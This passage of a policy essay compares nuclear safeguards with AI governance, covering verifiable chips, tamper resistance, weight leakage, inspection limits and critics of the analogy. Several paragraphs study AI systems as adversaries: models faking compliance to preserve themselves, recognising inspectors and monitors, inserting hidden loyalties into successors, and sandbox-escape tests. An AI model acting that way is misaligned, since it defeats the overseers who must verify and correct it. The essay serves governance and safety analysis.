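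Design information is not among the tools Krawec discusses in detail. Safeguards by design depends on it more than on any other part of the IAEA's system, because inspectors need to see a plant's layout while it can still be changed. An AI equivalent might be the plans of a data centre or the drawings of a chip.

Two other papers come closer to this idea. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, so that close monitoring would expose less. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes experts from rival states jointly reviewing a chip's design documents and source code, and investigating any choice that looked suspicious. Both proposals fit Madden's description of safeguards by design, which is building safeguards into a system instead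 of around it afterwards.

### Counterparts for the nuclear barriers

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explains why inspectors of AI data centres might need help from the hardware. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but no physical trace in a data centre would distinguish permitted from prohibited computing. The paper therefore considers controls built into chips, such as a licence that a chip needs in order to run. This published argument supports the table's match between safeguardability and verifiable chips. The other matches are inferences from what the terms mean.

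| Nuclear barrier | AI counterpart | What they have in common | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low material attractiveness | Missing dangerous knowledge | The product has civil uses but lacks something a weapon needs | Inference |
| Technical difficulty | Tamper resistance | Misuse takes extra work | Inference |
| Safeguardability | Monitorability | An overseer can follow what is happening | Inference |
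| Safeguardability | Verifiable chips | An inspector has something to check | *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* |

A model trained on filtered data most resembles low-enriched uranium. Both are useful as they are, and in both cases someone can restore what is missing. But a state needs an enrichment plant to turn reactor fuel into weapons material, whereas retraining the filtered protein models cost at most about $80 in computing. A model with internet access may also be able to look up a missing fact, while a state has no equivalent way to obtain uranium-235.

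The match between technical difficulty and tamper resistance is weaker because people can share an altered model. Every state that wants plutonium from its spent fuel has to reprocess that fuel, even if another state has already reprocessed its own. But the first person to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model can publish the result. If that work cost $1 million, others could still download the altered model for free. Tamper resistance therefore protects a model only until the most capable attacker willing to share the result succeeds. Nuclear know-how also spreads, as Khan's network showed, but his customers still had to build and run centrifuges.

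*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) proposes a non-proliferation programme that includes safeguards on AI models, control of chips and protection of weights. The programme is aimed at "rogue actors" such as terrorists, while the threat of mutual sabotage is meant to restrain rival states. This division resembles the one in nuclear non-proliferation, where technical barriers work better against thieves than against governments.

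### Who the adversary is

An AI developer under outside inspection is the closest equivalent of the host state, because it controls the weights, the staff and the records. Someone who steals the weights is a problem for physical protection and computer security. A user who retrains an open-weight model is more like the owner of a plant that no inspector will visit, except that there may be many thousands of such users.

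The AI system itself can also be an adversary, which has no nuclear counterpart. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare an AI race with earlier arms races. They regard losing control to the technology as a new danger, added to the risks of war and of falling behind a rival that earlier races also carried.

*AI Integrity* (2026) lists states, terrorist groups and misaligned AI agents among those who might secretly tamper with an AI system, for example by giving it a hidden loyalty. It rates terrorist groups as moderately likely to try but less likely than a state to succeed. In June 2026 it judged that AI models probably could not yet carry out such an attack but might be able to soon, and warned that a model helping to train its successor would have many opportunities. Frontier AI companies already use models to help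 write code, and the paper notes that many also aim to automate AI research.

The choice of adversary also affects what people mean by alignment. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one meaning, "takeover avoidance", that treats humans and future systems as adversaries, on the grounds that these systems may be smarter than people, seek more power to achieve their objectives, and have objectives that people failed to specify well. A developer who only wants a chatbot to follow instructions can use the same word without making any of these assumptions.

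### Alignment as intent or barrier

Missing knowledge limits a model regardless of its aims, just as low-enriched uranium limits a state regardless of what its government wants. Alignment is supposed to determine the aims themselves. A reactor has no aims, so nothing in its design corresponds to a model's trained disposition. The closest counterpart is the host state's intent.

*Against Coercion* (2026) gives a technical reason for this reading. Engineers write the algorithms that train a model, but they do not write the rules and concepts the model acquires. A safety rule is therefore a signal that the model weighs against others, not a constraint like a fixed line of code. In this respect it is more like a treaty obligation, which governments weigh against other interests, than a physical barrier such as a concrete wall. The paper adds that a system that acts to preserve itself could have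 an incentive to fake compliance. Iraq similarly worked secretly on enrichment while it was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The distinction matters when assessing risk. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of attempting serious harm during a task, and that 80 per cent of attempts would succeed:

chance of harm per task = 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.08 per cent

Better alignment might halve the chance of an attempt, and better barriers might halve the chance that an attempt succeeds. Either improvement would reduce the total chance of harm to 0.04 per cent. But if alignment failed completely and the model attempted harm every time, the chance of harm would be 80 per cent without the better barriers and 40 per cent with them. Barriers are most valuable when alignment has failed, and an assessor who counts alignment as a barrier would miss this.

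The Generation IV method avoids that mistake by assuming that the state has already decided to try. In its escape tests, AISI similarly told models to leave their sandboxes and excluded refusals from the main result. This prevents a model's good intentions from affecting that result, which is appropriate if the aim is to find out whether the monitor works.

Alignment can also act as a barrier, depending on the adversary. A model's refusal comes from its disposition, but it still obstructs a user who wants help with a weapon. The obstacle is weak if the user can retrain the model, because retraining changes that disposition. A state that buys a reactor can rebuild the plant, but retraining lets the user of an open-weight model also do something like replacing that state's government.

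Acton's argument that technology cannot remove a state's political wish for a bomb applies only partly to AI, because training does change a model's aims, although not always in the way the developer wants. Researchers can also test the result on many copies of the model, which nobody can do with a government. But training a model does not change the aims of the people who own or use it, so Acton's point still applies to them.

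### What inspectors can count and measure

An inventory can reveal that 8 kg of plutonium has been stolen, but not that a model's weights have been copied, because copying leaves the originals in place. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares training an AI model with enriching uranium, since each needs an input that is hard to produce. It acknowledges that nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to the release of model weights.

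Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, considers model weights more like encryption software than centrifuges. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed because people could copy the code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping a model's weights at a few monitored sites with protection against insiders. These measures might prevent a leak, but they could not recover weights that had already been copied.

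Inspectors would have more success counting chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes monitoring chip factories and registering every powerful AI chip in an international database. Its companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes chips that could confirm how much computing a training run used and whether it included certain types of data. Such chips could help show that a declaration was correct, but not that it was complete, since undeclared data centres could use other chips. Gomes adds that existing chips without these features would stay in use for years, so the system would start with a large gap in coverage.

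Measurement is a further difficulty. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, which experts on both sides could check against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI, and do not think research on models' internal workings is mature enough to provide evidence all experts would accept.

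Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that a nuclear inspector can measure isotopes without being as capable as the people who run the plant, whereas an AI evaluator may have to understand work beyond any human expert to judge what a model can do. Tests can show that a model has an ability, but they cannot prove that it lacks one.

These differences are real, but they can make the nuclear case look better than it is. No instrument can measure a government's intentions or a model's alignment. The IAEA can manage without one because a bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can measure. AI inspectors can measure the computing used to train a model, but once the model exists, its good and bad uses may need the same chips and weights. The lack of such an instrument is therefore a more serious problem for AI.

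A model may also recognise when it is being inspected, which a plant cannot do. In this respect too, a model resembles a host state, whose officials know when inspectors are in the building. The IAEA depends less on visits because it leaves cameras and seals in place, and AI developers can similarly monitor models during real work. Continuous monitoring would not remove the problem entirely, because a model might also recognise the monitor.

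### The critics' case and the replies

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in AI Frontiers, argues that the nuclear system works as an export cartel. Such a cartel must control an ingredient that others cannot get elsewhere, and AI has no equivalent of plutonium. Chips come closest. A few companies dominate their supply, but smugglers have taken large numbers to China, and other countries may learn to make them. More efficient methods can also reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

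The evidence on smuggling supports part of this argument. Gomes cites a US Justice Department case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be more than 5,000 chips, enough for a substantial data centre. Defenders of chip controls can reply that nuclear export controls were evaded too. Those controls still delayed some states and made others' purchases easier to trace, and chip controls could be useful in the same way even if some chips get through.

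Horowitz and Kahn also point out that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. This makes inspection harder because inspectors need to know what amount to look for. The IAEA can use 8 kg of plutonium as its threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but Gomes notes that someone can remove a model's safeguards with negligible computing. A threshold can direct inspectors to the largest projects, but it helps them little with altered copies.

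Afina and Lewis (2023) emphasise detection in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London research institute Chatham House. Weapons materials leave traces that inspectors can find even in tiny amounts, but software is hard or impossible to contain, especially after its developer has published it. This is the critics' strongest point about open-weight models, but it applies less well to training a frontier model, which is much harder to hide.

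Afina and Lewis also call IAEA safeguards extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq in the late 1980s. That is generous, since inspectors missed Iran's centrifuge programme for about 18 years. Nuclear inspection has fallen short of the ideal, and AI verification may never reach it either. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues, in Hatz's summary, that governments might reduce the problems of AI verification to a level they have already managed with nuclear weapons. They would have to focus on things they can verify, such as chips, and develop the methods in advance.

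Another objection is that nuclear power has a clear boundary between civil and military work and AI does not. Klyman and Piliero (2024) rightly note in *AI and the A-bomb* that the same AI system could help a scientist design a drug and a terrorist make a nerve agent, but they overstate the nuclear boundary when they say that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose. Japan built its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to make reactor fuel, and much of the work on safeguards exists because the boundary is unclear.

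Hatz defends the analogy on different grounds, arguing that it gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, helps them learn from failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These uses don't require AI to work like a reactor, and finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that any particular nuclear measure would work for AI, so a government deciding whether to pay for verifiable chips would still need evidence about the chips themselves.

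*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) offers the more practical defence that an international agency need not start with inspections. The IAEA had no model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, by this paper's count thirteen years after the agency was founded. The paper proposes leaving trial inspections of the largest data centres until a fifth phase. This answers the complaint that governments are not ready for an AI inspectorate, but AI has been advancing much faster than nuclear power did, and thirteen years may be too long to wait. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the IAEA depends on states' consent and cannot enforce its findings alone, and that an AI agency would probably face similar limits.

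The critics would rather copy other institutions. Afina and Lewis suggest a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases, audits and risk assessments. Unlike the IAEA, such a regulator could refuse to approve a product until its maker changes the design. It could, for example, require a developer to keep a model's reasoning readable, much as a nuclear regulator could make safeguards by design a condition of a licence. But it would have no power over developers abroad, so it would do little to reassure a government that suspected a foreign rival of secretly training a dangerous model.
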